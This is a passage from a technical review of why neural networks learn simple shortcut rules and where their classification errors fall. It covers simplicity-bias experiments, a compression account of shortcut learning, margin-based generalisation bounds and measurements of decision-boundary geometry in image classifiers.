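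The two rules in this example are equally simple, so the example shows only what the errors look like once a network has learned the wrong one. Whether networks learn the simpler of two rules has to be tested by experiment.

### Networks that ignored the harder features

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features predict the label and some are simpler than others. In one dataset, each example had 50 coordinates. One cut on the first coordinate separated the labels perfectly. Each of the other 49 could also do so, but needed four cuts because the labels alternated over five slabs.

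Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, so that they no longer match the labels, shows whether a trained network uses that feature. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple coordinate when there were 249 slab coordinates. Networks could learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple coordinate was removed.

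The same thing happened with images. Each one had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the photographs. Conflicting inputs, such as a 0 with a truck, show which rule a network has learned. The training labels fit both rules, so whether putting that image in the car class is an error depends on which rule the labeller meant.

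In a further experiment, the simple coordinate was less predictive than the others. For 10% of examples it fell between −0.1 and 0.1, where it carried no information about the label, so a classifier using it alone could be at most 95% accurate. The other coordinates, now with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, and shuffling the simple coordinate again reduced their accuracy to chance. They scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative cases without learning the slabs.

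Shortcut errors can be far from the true boundary and near the learned one, as these last errors show. They all have a simple coordinate within 0.1 of zero, so they should be close to the network's main cut. Yet they can lie in the middle of a slab, well away from any edge of the rule that works perfectly.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the simple coordinate is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The harder coordinate is 0 for one label and either +1 or −1, equally often, for the other. Early in training, the gradient for a weight depends on the average product of the label and that weight's coordinate. For the simple coordinate this product is always 1. For the harder one it averages 0 because the +1s and −1s cancel. Only the weight on the simple coordinate grows, and it ends up larger than the other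 by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The gradient vanished on Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's fractals through the same kind of cancellation. The theorem covers only a small, fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't explain why the network still favors the simple feature later in training.

### How many examples does it take to drop a shortcut?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network chooses between rules as if it had to send the training labels to someone in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts: a description of the rule, which has a fixed cost L, and corrections to its predictions, which cost c bits per example on average. With N examples, the total is

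$$L+Nc.$$

A simple rule has a low L and a complex, accurate rule has a low c. The complex rule becomes cheaper when

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}}-c_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits and errs 5% of the time, while an exact rule costs 2,000 bits. A label to which a rule gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. If the shortcut gives 95% to the label it predicts, each correct prediction costs 0.074 bits and each error 4.32 bits, for an average of

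$$0.95\times0.074+0.05\times4.32\approx0.286.$$

The exact rule adds no bits per example, but it takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the shortcut, which adds 0.286 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut's total is 386 bits, far below the exact rule's 2,000. The exact rule has the smaller total only after about 6,600 examples.

| Shortcut's error rate | Bits per example | Examples before the exact rule wins | Exceptions among them |
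|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 | 2,600 | 530 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 6,600 | 330 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 23,500 | 235 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 167,000 | 167 |

The last column varies much less than the one before it. Learning the exact rule takes a few hundred exceptions to the shortcut, and if exceptions are rare, only a huge dataset will contain that many. Adding examples that contradict the shortcut should therefore work far better than adding ordinary ones.

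The account may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept the 95% feature. That feature is uninformative for a tenth of the examples, whose labels take one bit each to encode, so learning the slabs saves only 0.1 bits per example. Without the simple feature, the networks would have to guess every label, so learning the slabs would save one bit per example. Networks should therefore need about ten times as many examples to learn the slabs when the simple feature is present. A training set could easily be large enough for them to learn the slabs without the simple feature but too small when it is present. Repeating the experiment with larger training sets would test this.

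Marty and colleagues tested their account on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour was right 75% of the time. The account predicts that networks use colour when there are few examples and shape when there are more.

In another version, shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time, while colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels together always gave it. To use them, a network had to learn 100 arbitrary watermark patterns. Under this account, networks should use shape at first, then switch to colour and the watermark once they have enough data. A network that switches will fail on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks, so more data can also make shortcut errors worse.

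To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues first measured the complexity of each rule. They trained networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the earlier networks predicted new labels than the final one did. They then trained ordinary networks on all the features together and recorded the sample size at which the networks changed which feature they mainly relied on. Across many settings of noise and watermark count, the predicted and observed switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

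The agreement is impressive, but the test measures how simple a rule is by how many examples a network needs to learn it. The account therefore predicts when a network will drop colour for shape but doesn't explain why colour is easy for it to learn. The tests also used only one type of network, a small one with two hidden layers. These networks switched less sharply than the theory predicts, using a mixture of both features around the predicted point. Errors in the region of disagreement should therefore decrease gradually over a range of sample sizes instead of disappearing all at once.

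### Tasks where the bias hurts

If a network learns a shortcut because the shortcut is easy for it to learn, changing the network should change which rule it learns. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by replacing ReLU with activation functions learned for each task. Each function consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

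Learning the activation function brought almost no improvement in ordinary image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version much like one already in wide use. The gains came on tasks whose target functions change abruptly or repeat. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with wrap-around, a single learned function averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. On 16 tabular datasets, where a change of weekday can change the answer completely, learned functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees.

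The best results on tabular data came from passing each input column through its own learned function before the main network. This produced sharp boundaries at particular values of a column. Teney and colleagues suggest that a transformer's embedding layer plays a similar role, which fits how easily Casper's network learned its irregular stripes.

They also repeated the test with digits and photographs, using ten classes. The ReLU network scored at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function shifted the network towards relying on the photographs, and another shifted it towards the digits. The search for these functions used held-out pictures in which only the desired half was informative, so someone had to know which feature was the right one. The method therefore can't fix unknown shortcuts. With long enough training, the networks also went back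 to relying mainly on the simpler features.

These collages are artificial, as were most earlier demonstrations. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in real pictures where fine texture matters more than shape, including tissue scans, fabrics and types of ground. They removed the lowest frequencies, which are the most gradual variations across a picture, from both the training and test pictures, and trained networks from scratch. Removing this information should not help a network that would otherwise use all of it well.

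Removing slow (low-frequency) components from the pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%. On the ground pictures, a set of about 30,000 photographs of 40 surfaces, removing only the slowest component, the average level of each colour channel, raised mean accuracy over six training settings from 69.0% to 76.0%. Removing more components added less than one percentage point. Fog mostly alters slow components, and removing them improved accuracy on foggy test pictures by up to 40%.

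Part of the gain could come from easier training, because subtracting the average colour also removes differences in lighting. But networks trained on intact ground pictures lost 28% in accuracy when the average colour was missing from the test pictures, so they did depend on it heavily. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on fabrics fell for two vision transformers, which process a picture in patches. Accuracy also fell by about 1% on galaxies and satellite images, where the slow components seem to carry useful information.

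### Does the bias come from the architecture or from training?

Some researchers attribute the bias to the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that untrained networks with random weights already compute mostly simple functions, as measured by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. This depends on common components, especially ReLU. ReLU networks stay simple at any depth and weight size, while networks with other activation functions can become complex as their weights grow.

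Training may also find simple solutions more often because they take up more of the weight space. Şirin and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis in which Chiang and colleagues found that, in Shah and colleagues' example, the simple solution takes up about a million times as much of the weight space as the complex one. Even a search that doesn't use gradients would then usually find the simple solution first, and Chiang and colleagues observed this too.

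Evidence that training contributes to simplicity bias comes from changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, while keeping the network fixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks, using clusters of points with two labels. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that passed needlessly close to some of the data, while Adam produced a bent boundary closer to the best possible one.

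*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a similar contrast in networks without activation functions. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them all at the same speed, so it loses the simple-first order.

If the untrained network's bias determined what it learned, the starting weights should still affect the network after training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the size of the random starting weights in networks trained on CIFAR-10. With plain gradient descent in small steps, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted over 99.5% of its training labels. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap essentially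 unchanged. The gap was about 4 points with Adam and zero with the standard recipe, which combines larger steps with a steady shrinking of the weights. The standard recipe also gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

So the starting weights matter little under the usual methods, but the architecture may still matter. Das and colleagues measured accuracy rather than simplicity, and a network keeps its activation function after training has changed its starting weights. Teney and colleagues found direct evidence that the architecture still matters when they randomly changed the weights of trained networks. The networks with learned input functions became much more complex than the ReLU networks did, so complex functions were more common around the trained solution as well as at the start.

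Changing either the activation function or the optimiser alone can alter the bias, so neither fully explains it. Ordinary changes to either may have little effect, though. Shah and colleagues got the same extreme result with several activation functions and optimisers. On Şirin and colleagues' ground pictures, removing the slowest component raised accuracy by 7.0 points with gradient descent and 6.3 with Adam. The networks trained with Adam seem to have depended on the shortcut almost as much as those trained with gradient descent, despite Adam's advantage on synthetic clusters.

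## What does margin theory predict about errors?

A boundary far from the data, like the one learned with Adam on the synthetic clusters, seems safer than one close to the data. Margin theory is an attempt to make this precise. It includes results about the output margins on the training examples, the boundary that very long training approaches, and the number of inputs near the true boundary. Only the last involves the true boundary, so it is the most informative about where errors fall.

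### Bounds on the error rate

A generalisation bound uses measurements on the training examples to guarantee a maximum error rate on new inputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best known. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives it in a simple form. For a chosen threshold τ and n training examples, with high probability,

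$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training examples with output margin}\le\tau\;+\;\text{roughly}\;\frac{s_1s_2\cdots s_L}{\tau\sqrt n}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer i's weights, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. The full version also includes the size of the inputs and a correction for how the weights are distributed. Raising τ shrinks the last term but usually increases the share of examples below the threshold.

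The bound includes the product of norms because raw scores have no fixed scale. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the product and every output margin, so their ratio stays the same. Without the product, scaling up the weights could make the last term arbitrarily small, which is why *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls the normalisation critical for a valid bound.

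Normalised margins reflect how hard a task is. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and again with random ones. The raw output margins looked similar in both cases, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, an easy task, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10.

A normalised margin also gives some information about where errors occur. In a ReLU network with a single output whose sign decides the label, the output margin divided by the product of norms is a lower bound on the input margin. Each correctly labelled training example is therefore the centre of a ball that the learned boundary doesn't enter. The network can make an error inside that ball only if the true boundary passes through it.

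A margin around each training point rules out errors only near that point, so in high dimensions errors remain possible almost everywhere. On Gilmer and colleagues' 500-dimensional spheres, errors lay so close to typical points that balls around the training points, if small enough to contain no errors, would cover a negligible part of the sphere.

The bounds are usually too loose to narrow down even the total number of errors by much. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, and 50,000 training examples. The product of the norms is 1,024 and the last term is about 4.6/τ, so the threshold τ must be about 92 to bring that term down to 5%. Raising each norm by just 10% makes the term 2.6 times as large. The product is also a worst case, since it assumes that the directions each layer stretches most line up with those of the next.

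Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, describe almost all generalisation bounds as vacuous, and recent work has not solved the problem. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that bounds based on weight norms can rank networks in the wrong order. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) cites informative bounds for two-layer networks and newer ones that exploit sparse connections or low-rank weights, but reports that most norm-based bounds still contain the product. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) also describes bounds that compare a norm-based complexity with the margin.

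*When Quantum Meets AI* nevertheless counts margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of performance on new data. The two assessments are compatible because a measure can rank networks well without giving a useful error percentage, and the norms in a bound may make it uninformative even when its margin part is informative.

Even a tight bound would limit only the total error rate. A 5% rate could come from errors in a thin band along the boundary or from one missed island. The bound also applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training examples, so it would not cover the earlier shortcut's failure on evenly spread inputs.

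### Why long training widens margins

Although the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), depends only on the output margin m, training on it can push the boundary away from the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x. Their result requires that some choice of w labels every training example correctly. For large margins the loss is close to e^(−m), and the argument goes as follows:

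1. The loss approaches zero only if every output margin grows without limit, so the weights w must keep growing. The boundary depends only on their direction.
2. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to e^(−m). Take two examples whose margins are 1 and 2 when w has length 1. The closer one pulls 2.7 times as hard. When w has length 10, the margins are 10 and 20, and the closer one pulls 22,000 times as hard.
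3. Late in training, nearly all of the pull therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors. Since w keeps growing, their contributions eventually outweigh everything that came before.
4. The direction of w approaches a weighted sum of the support vectors, with no negative weights. This is exactly the condition for the boundary whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible.

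Training approaches the maximum margin very slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the shortfall from the maximum margin is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss to a thousandth of its value but only halves the shortfall. As a result, the boundary can keep moving long after the training error has reached zero.

What counts as the maximum margin also depends on how the intercept is handled and where zero falls on the input scale. The boundary w·x = 0 has to pass through the origin, so an intercept b is usually added as the weight on a constant input of 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then keeps w² + b² small, whereas the widest margin requires only a small w². Suppose a single input has a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 9. The cutoff farthest from both is 4, but gradient descent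 approaches 1. If the true cutoff is also 4, the network misclassifies everything between 1 and 4. Shifting the scale so that the examples lie at −5 and 5 removes the problem, because gradient descent then approaches the midpoint.

### What is known for deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without intercepts have this property, and the power is the number of layers, L. The normalised margin is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by the L-th power of the length of the weight vector. Lyu and Li proved that once the network fits its training data well enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases.

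Their experiments support this. On MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network kept growing after the network had fitted the data, but it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. Longer training also noticeably increased the distance from both training and test examples to the learned boundary.

A margin that keeps growing need not reach the maximum. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, but a point can meet these conditions without being a maximum, just as a saddle has zero slope at its center like a hilltop. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the limit is the global maximum for fully connected networks without activation functions. For two-layer ReLU networks, they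 showed that the limit may not even be a local maximum, and that on some datasets random starting weights lead to such a limit with positive probability.

Suppose a network with two hidden ReLU units is trained on two points with the same label, at (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25). If the second unit starts out inactive on both points, it receives no gradient and never changes. The first unit then has to classify both points, and the normalised margin approaches 0.125, whereas it would be about 0.26 with one unit for each point.

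Recent work has mostly extended the theory to more kinds of networks and training methods. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including many with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers other optimisers and recounts earlier findings that different methods can maximise margins that measure the size of the weights differently. One analysis found that Adam favours the same margin as gradient descent, but a later one found that the way training divides the data into batches can change which margin Adam favours. *Position* (2026) proposes checking whether the last layer in complex models turns towards the maximum-margin direction.

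Margin theory is consistent with the finding that gradient descent can draw a boundary too close to the data. The theorems for deep networks concern the output margin relative to weight size, in the limit of infinite training. Maximizing that margin does not necessarily maximize the input margin, which is the distance from the data to the boundary, and real training stops before the limit.

If training did maximise the input margin, the boundary would run midway between the closest examples with different labels. Errors would then fall mostly in the gaps between those examples, and would be most common where the gaps are wide. A missed island that contains no examples would stay missed, because there would be no example inside it to move the boundary. Mislabelled examples would also do more damage. Once fitted, a mislabelled example becomes a support vector, so further training should push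 the boundary away from it and enlarge the false island around it.

### When few inputs lie near the true boundary

The statistical margin condition describes the data and has nothing to do with the network. It requires that, for every distance t,

$$P(\text{input lies within } t \text{ of the true boundary})\;\le\;C\,t^{\gamma}.$$

The power γ is the margin exponent. If inputs are evenly spread, the probability that an input falls in the band around the boundary is proportional to the band's volume. γ is then 1 for a smooth boundary and equals the uncertainty exponent for a fractal one. A larger γ means that inputs are rarer near the boundary.

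If the band argument applies and the learned boundary is never more than e from the true one, the error rate is at most Ce^γ. For example, suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1, symmetrically distributed around a true cutoff of 0, and an input falls within t of the cutoff with probability exactly t^γ. A network that puts the cutoff at e misclassifies the inputs between 0 and e, which have probability e^γ/2.

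| Margin exponent γ | Inputs near the true cutoff | Error rate, cutoff at 0.1 | Error rate, cutoff at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | crowded | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| 1 | evenly spread | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | sparse | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| 5 | very rare | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 6.4 million |

The misclassified stretch is the same in every row of a column, but the distribution of errors within it differs. With evenly spread inputs, the average error lies halfway between the true and learned cutoffs. With γ = 5, it lies five sixths of the way from the true cutoff to the learned one, because inputs near the true cutoff are rare. Errors in such data should therefore have small input margins, even when comparatively far from the true boundary.

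Training examples are just as rare near the true cutoff, so the network has fewer nearby examples to use in placing its own. With 100 examples, the nearest one is typically about 0.01 from the true cutoff when γ = 1 and about 0.4 when γ = 5. The learned cutoff could be off by a similar distance, which gives an error rate on the order of 1% in both cases, because only about one input in a hundred falls that close. A low error rate is therefore poor evidence that the learned boundary is close to the true one.

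### How fast can the error fall?

With a single cutoff, the error rate is roughly proportional to 1/n, whatever γ is. A boundary in many dimensions takes far more examples to pin down. How many depends on how irregular it can be. Suppose its curvature stays below a fixed limit, labels are free of noise and inputs are evenly spread. The best possible error rate in d dimensions is then proportional to

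$$n^{-2/(d+1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This follows from the general lower limit of Petersen and Voigtlaender and from Meyer (2022), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting*. With 11 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples.

Noisy labels slow learning further. The usual assumption in that case, the Tsybakov noise condition, limits how often an input's label is close to a coin flip. It is often called a margin condition too, although it doesn't involve distance. Mammen and Tsybakov worked out the optimal rate in 1999, but the best rate proved for neural networks was slower until 2022, when Meyer proved an optimal rate under additional conditions, as did Hu and colleagues. With 11 input variables, a boundary of bounded curvature and one moderate noise level, halving the error took about 90 times as many examples under the older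 neural network result and 16 times as many at the optimal rate. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to boundaries along which the classes are well separated in some places and barely separated in others.

If the boundary has a simpler structure, the exponent doesn't depend on the input dimension. In Meyer's results, it depends instead on how many variables each step of a formula for the boundary combines. A boundary that is a sum of one-variable functions is as easy to learn in 101 dimensions as in two, apart from constant factors.

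Another such family is the Barron class, whose boundaries are combinations of waves in which the sum of each wave's height times its frequency is finite. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2022) guaranteed an error rate of about n^(−1/4) for evenly spread inputs in any dimension. Petersen and Voigtlaender then improved this to the cube-root rate described earlier and proved that it is nearly the best possible.

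García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, added the statistical margin condition. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their rate is

$$n^{-\gamma/(2+\gamma)}.$$

This is the cube-root rate when γ = 1, and it approaches 1/n as γ grows. They also quote a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues for smooth boundaries. With noise-free labels, that result amounts to dividing d − 1 by γ, so the dimension stops mattering only if γ grows with it. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, cover the extreme case where no inputs lie within some fixed distance of a piecewise smooth boundary. The rate then doesn't depend on the dimension.

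The table gives the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve the error, ignoring logarithms and assuming noise-free labels.

| True boundary | Margin exponent γ | 2 inputs | 11 inputs | 101 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded curvature | 1 | 2.8 | 64 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bounded curvature | 5 | 2.1 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Bounded curvature, sum of one-variable functions | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
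| Barron class | 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Barron class | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

In two dimensions the Barron class is harder than bounded curvature, because it allows arbitrarily sharp bends. Its advantage appears only in high dimensions.

Dimension still affects the constants. Under García and Petersen's bound on how well a network of a given size can approximate the boundary, a network with 784 inputs needs about 3,600 times as many units as one with 3 inputs for the same guarantee when γ = 5. The rates apply to the network that best fits the training data, which gradient descent may not find. Meyer acknowledges that computing the classifier in his theorems is typically infeasible.

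García and Petersen tested their rate on points inside and outside part of a sphere, in 3 and 50 dimensions, and on 784-pixel MNIST images of 0s and 1s. They varied γ from 0.1 to 5 by randomly deleting points near the boundary. On the images, using about 35 times as many examples cut the test loss almost 100-fold for γ = 5 and roughly 10-fold for γ = 0.1.

This supports the prediction that learning is faster when fewer inputs lie near the boundary, but it doesn't confirm the formula. For γ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a drop of only about 16%. The method of deleting points may explain part of the difference. It keeps a point at distance s with probability proportional to s^γ, so if the original points were evenly spread near the boundary, the true exponent is γ + 1. At the lowest setting, the exponent would then be 1.1 instead of 0.1. For the images, García and Petersen also had to use another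 network's output to estimate distances, after discarding the images that network misclassified. The image results are therefore weaker evidence about distance to the true boundary than the results on spheres, where they could calculate it exactly.

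## Do errors in large networks sit at low margins and high curvature?

Nobody can calculate how far a photograph is from the true boundary, so studies of image classifiers measure the learned boundary instead. Several have found that wrong answers have smaller score gaps than right ones, and one found smaller input margins too. It is still unknown whether wrong answers sit where the boundary bends sharply, because the most detailed curvature measurements cover only images that the networks classified correctly.

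### Measuring a boundary in thousands of dimensions

The first step is to find the nearest label change. A common search method, DeepFool, repeatedly applies the estimate from the start of this report, the score gap divided by the length of its gradient. Suppose the network gives image x the label k. For every other label l, DeepFool treats the scores f as changing at a constant rate and calculates the shortest move that would make l and k tie:

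$$\delta=\frac{f_k(x)-f_l(x)}{\lVert\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\rVert^2}\,\bigl(\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\bigr).$$

It makes the shortest of these moves, recalculates the gradients and continues until the label changes. The total distance moved is an upper bound on the input margin.

We can learn little about a boundary with 3,071 dimensions from one nearby point. Paiton and colleagues therefore repeat their own version of the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They also choose 100 random directions in the space these directions span and find the boundary along each. Some earlier studies clipped pixel values to the permitted range, which tilts the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked two of these studies' methods on 100 handwritten digits, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

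The last step is to calculate the principal curvatures at the points found. The boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat facets, so this step needs a workaround. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes the usual one, which estimates curvature from differences between nearby points and so implicitly replaces the facets with a smooth surface. The estimate can then depend on how far apart those points are.

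Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and tested two of them on spheres, where every principal curvature is one over the radius. Their objection to the first formula, from 2016, seems minor. All nine errors they list for it equal 1/(nr) for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, which is the average error that n − 1 correct curvatures and one extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the boundary, would give. The extra zero hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. The second formula, from a 2019 thesis, fails to rescale the gradient to length 1. In one case it was off by about 150,000 when the correct value was 0.1.

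### One hundred correctly classified photographs

Paiton and colleagues studied two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10. One copy of each had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network and teaches it their original labels. They chose 100 test images, ten per class, and found 50 perpendicular directions for each image.

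The table uses their accuracy figures for ResNet-50 to show what share of the 100 images changed label within a given distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each by about one grey level out of 255.

| Distance | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
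|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With ordinary training, nearly every image is therefore close to the boundary in at least ten perpendicular directions. The boundary usually stays close between these directions too, and the distance to it grows smoothly as more directions are added. This is evidence against the idea that thin, isolated spikes of other labels reach towards each image. The averages are probably somewhat low, because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range, which in some cases were more than half of the points.

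They measured curvature for ResNet-50 on 50 of the images, in ten directions each, using smooth versions of the networks. The boundary curved more between an image and its misleading copies than between two test images. It also curved more in the directions their search had found than in random ones. With ordinary training, the boundary near an image bent away from the image on average. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near the images and between them.

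Geometry explains part of this flattening. At the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary can't curve around the image more tightly than a circle centred on the image and passing through that point, or it would come closer to the image somewhere else. The curvature towards the image can therefore be at most 10 when the boundary is 0.1 away, but only 1 when it is 1 away, so moving the boundary away lowers the limit. The limit doesn't apply to bending away from the image, which was more common with ordinary training, so it can't explain the whole effect.

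All of these measurements come from images that the networks classified correctly, so they can't show whether misclassified images lie closer to the boundary or to its sharp bends.

In experiments by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training gave ResNet-50 a flatter and more distant boundary but nearly doubled its error rate, from 4.75% to 9.2%. This is a reason not to judge a network's accuracy from its boundary's geometry. The two architectures had similar boundaries after ordinary training, and Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than architecture or accuracy. The conclusion rests mainly on four networks, although repeated experiments on handwritten digits gave largely consistent results.

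### Why right answers can be close to the boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that such alterations exist for virtually every correctly classified image, although the same networks tolerate a lot of random noise.

Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2016 how both can be true. Take a flat boundary at distance r from an image in d dimensions. A random direction points mostly sideways, and only about 1/√d of each step leads towards the boundary. Reaching it therefore takes a distance of about

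$$r\sqrt d.$$

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If r is 0.25, the worst-case change averages one grey level per pixel value, while random noise would need to average about 64. A search confined to m random dimensions has to go a distance of about r√(d/m). Searching 1% of the dimensions is therefore enough to find a change only ten times as long as the shortest.

The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues covers curved boundaries only if the curvature, measured at the boundary's tightest bend, is small. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, that curvature times the distance to the boundary must be below 0.000065. But they report that the theorem's estimates were very accurate for real networks. Either those boundaries are extremely flat in most directions, or the rule also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover.

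The same group's later work pointed to the first explanation. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) studied boundaries near natural images and, according to Mickisch and colleagues' summary, found them flat in most directions and curved in only a few, tending to bend away from the image. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) argued that many images share some of the directions in which the boundary curves around them, which would explain why one fixed change can mislead a network on many images. Moving sideways from an image never reaches a flat boundary, but it reaches one that curves around the image with curvature k after about √(2r/k), where r is the image's distance from the boundary. For r = 0.1 and k = 2, that is about 0.32.

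Correctly classified inputs normally have small margins too, so a small input margin can't identify an error by itself. If an adversarial change is too small for a person to notice, the altered image should still be about as far from the true boundary as before. The network's error is then near the learned boundary but possibly far from the true one.

### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

Output margins are negative for every wrong answer, so using them to compare right and wrong answers would be circular. Studies instead use the score gap or the network's confidence (the probability it gives to its chosen label), neither of which requires knowing the correct label. They usually summarize the comparison with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a larger value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the measure is no better than chance at separating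 right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the score gap with label stability. To measure stability, they made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and recorded how often the network's label stayed the same. In four of the five cases below, they trained only a new last layer on top of features learned on ImageNet.

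| Images | Training | AUROC, score gap | AUROC, label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | last layer only | 0.950 | 0.766 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole network | 0.921 | 0.781 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | last layer only | 0.891 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10 | last layer only | 0.883 | 0.737 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | last layer only | 0.773 | 0.616 |

Wrong answers clearly tend to have smaller score gaps than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of images, and the gaps for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, so that the gap separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92. The 10% of images with the smallest gaps would then contain about two thirds of the errors, but the network would have classified about half of those images correctly.

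Kalita and Singh also proved that a change to an image can flip its label only if the scores move by at least the gap divided by √2. Among images with similar gaps, the distance the scores moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. If that distance is a rough guide to how steeply the scores change around an image, dividing the gap by the steepness to estimate the input margin would add little information about errors. But the distance may be a poor guide, because rotation and blur don't change an image in the direction that moves the scores fastest.

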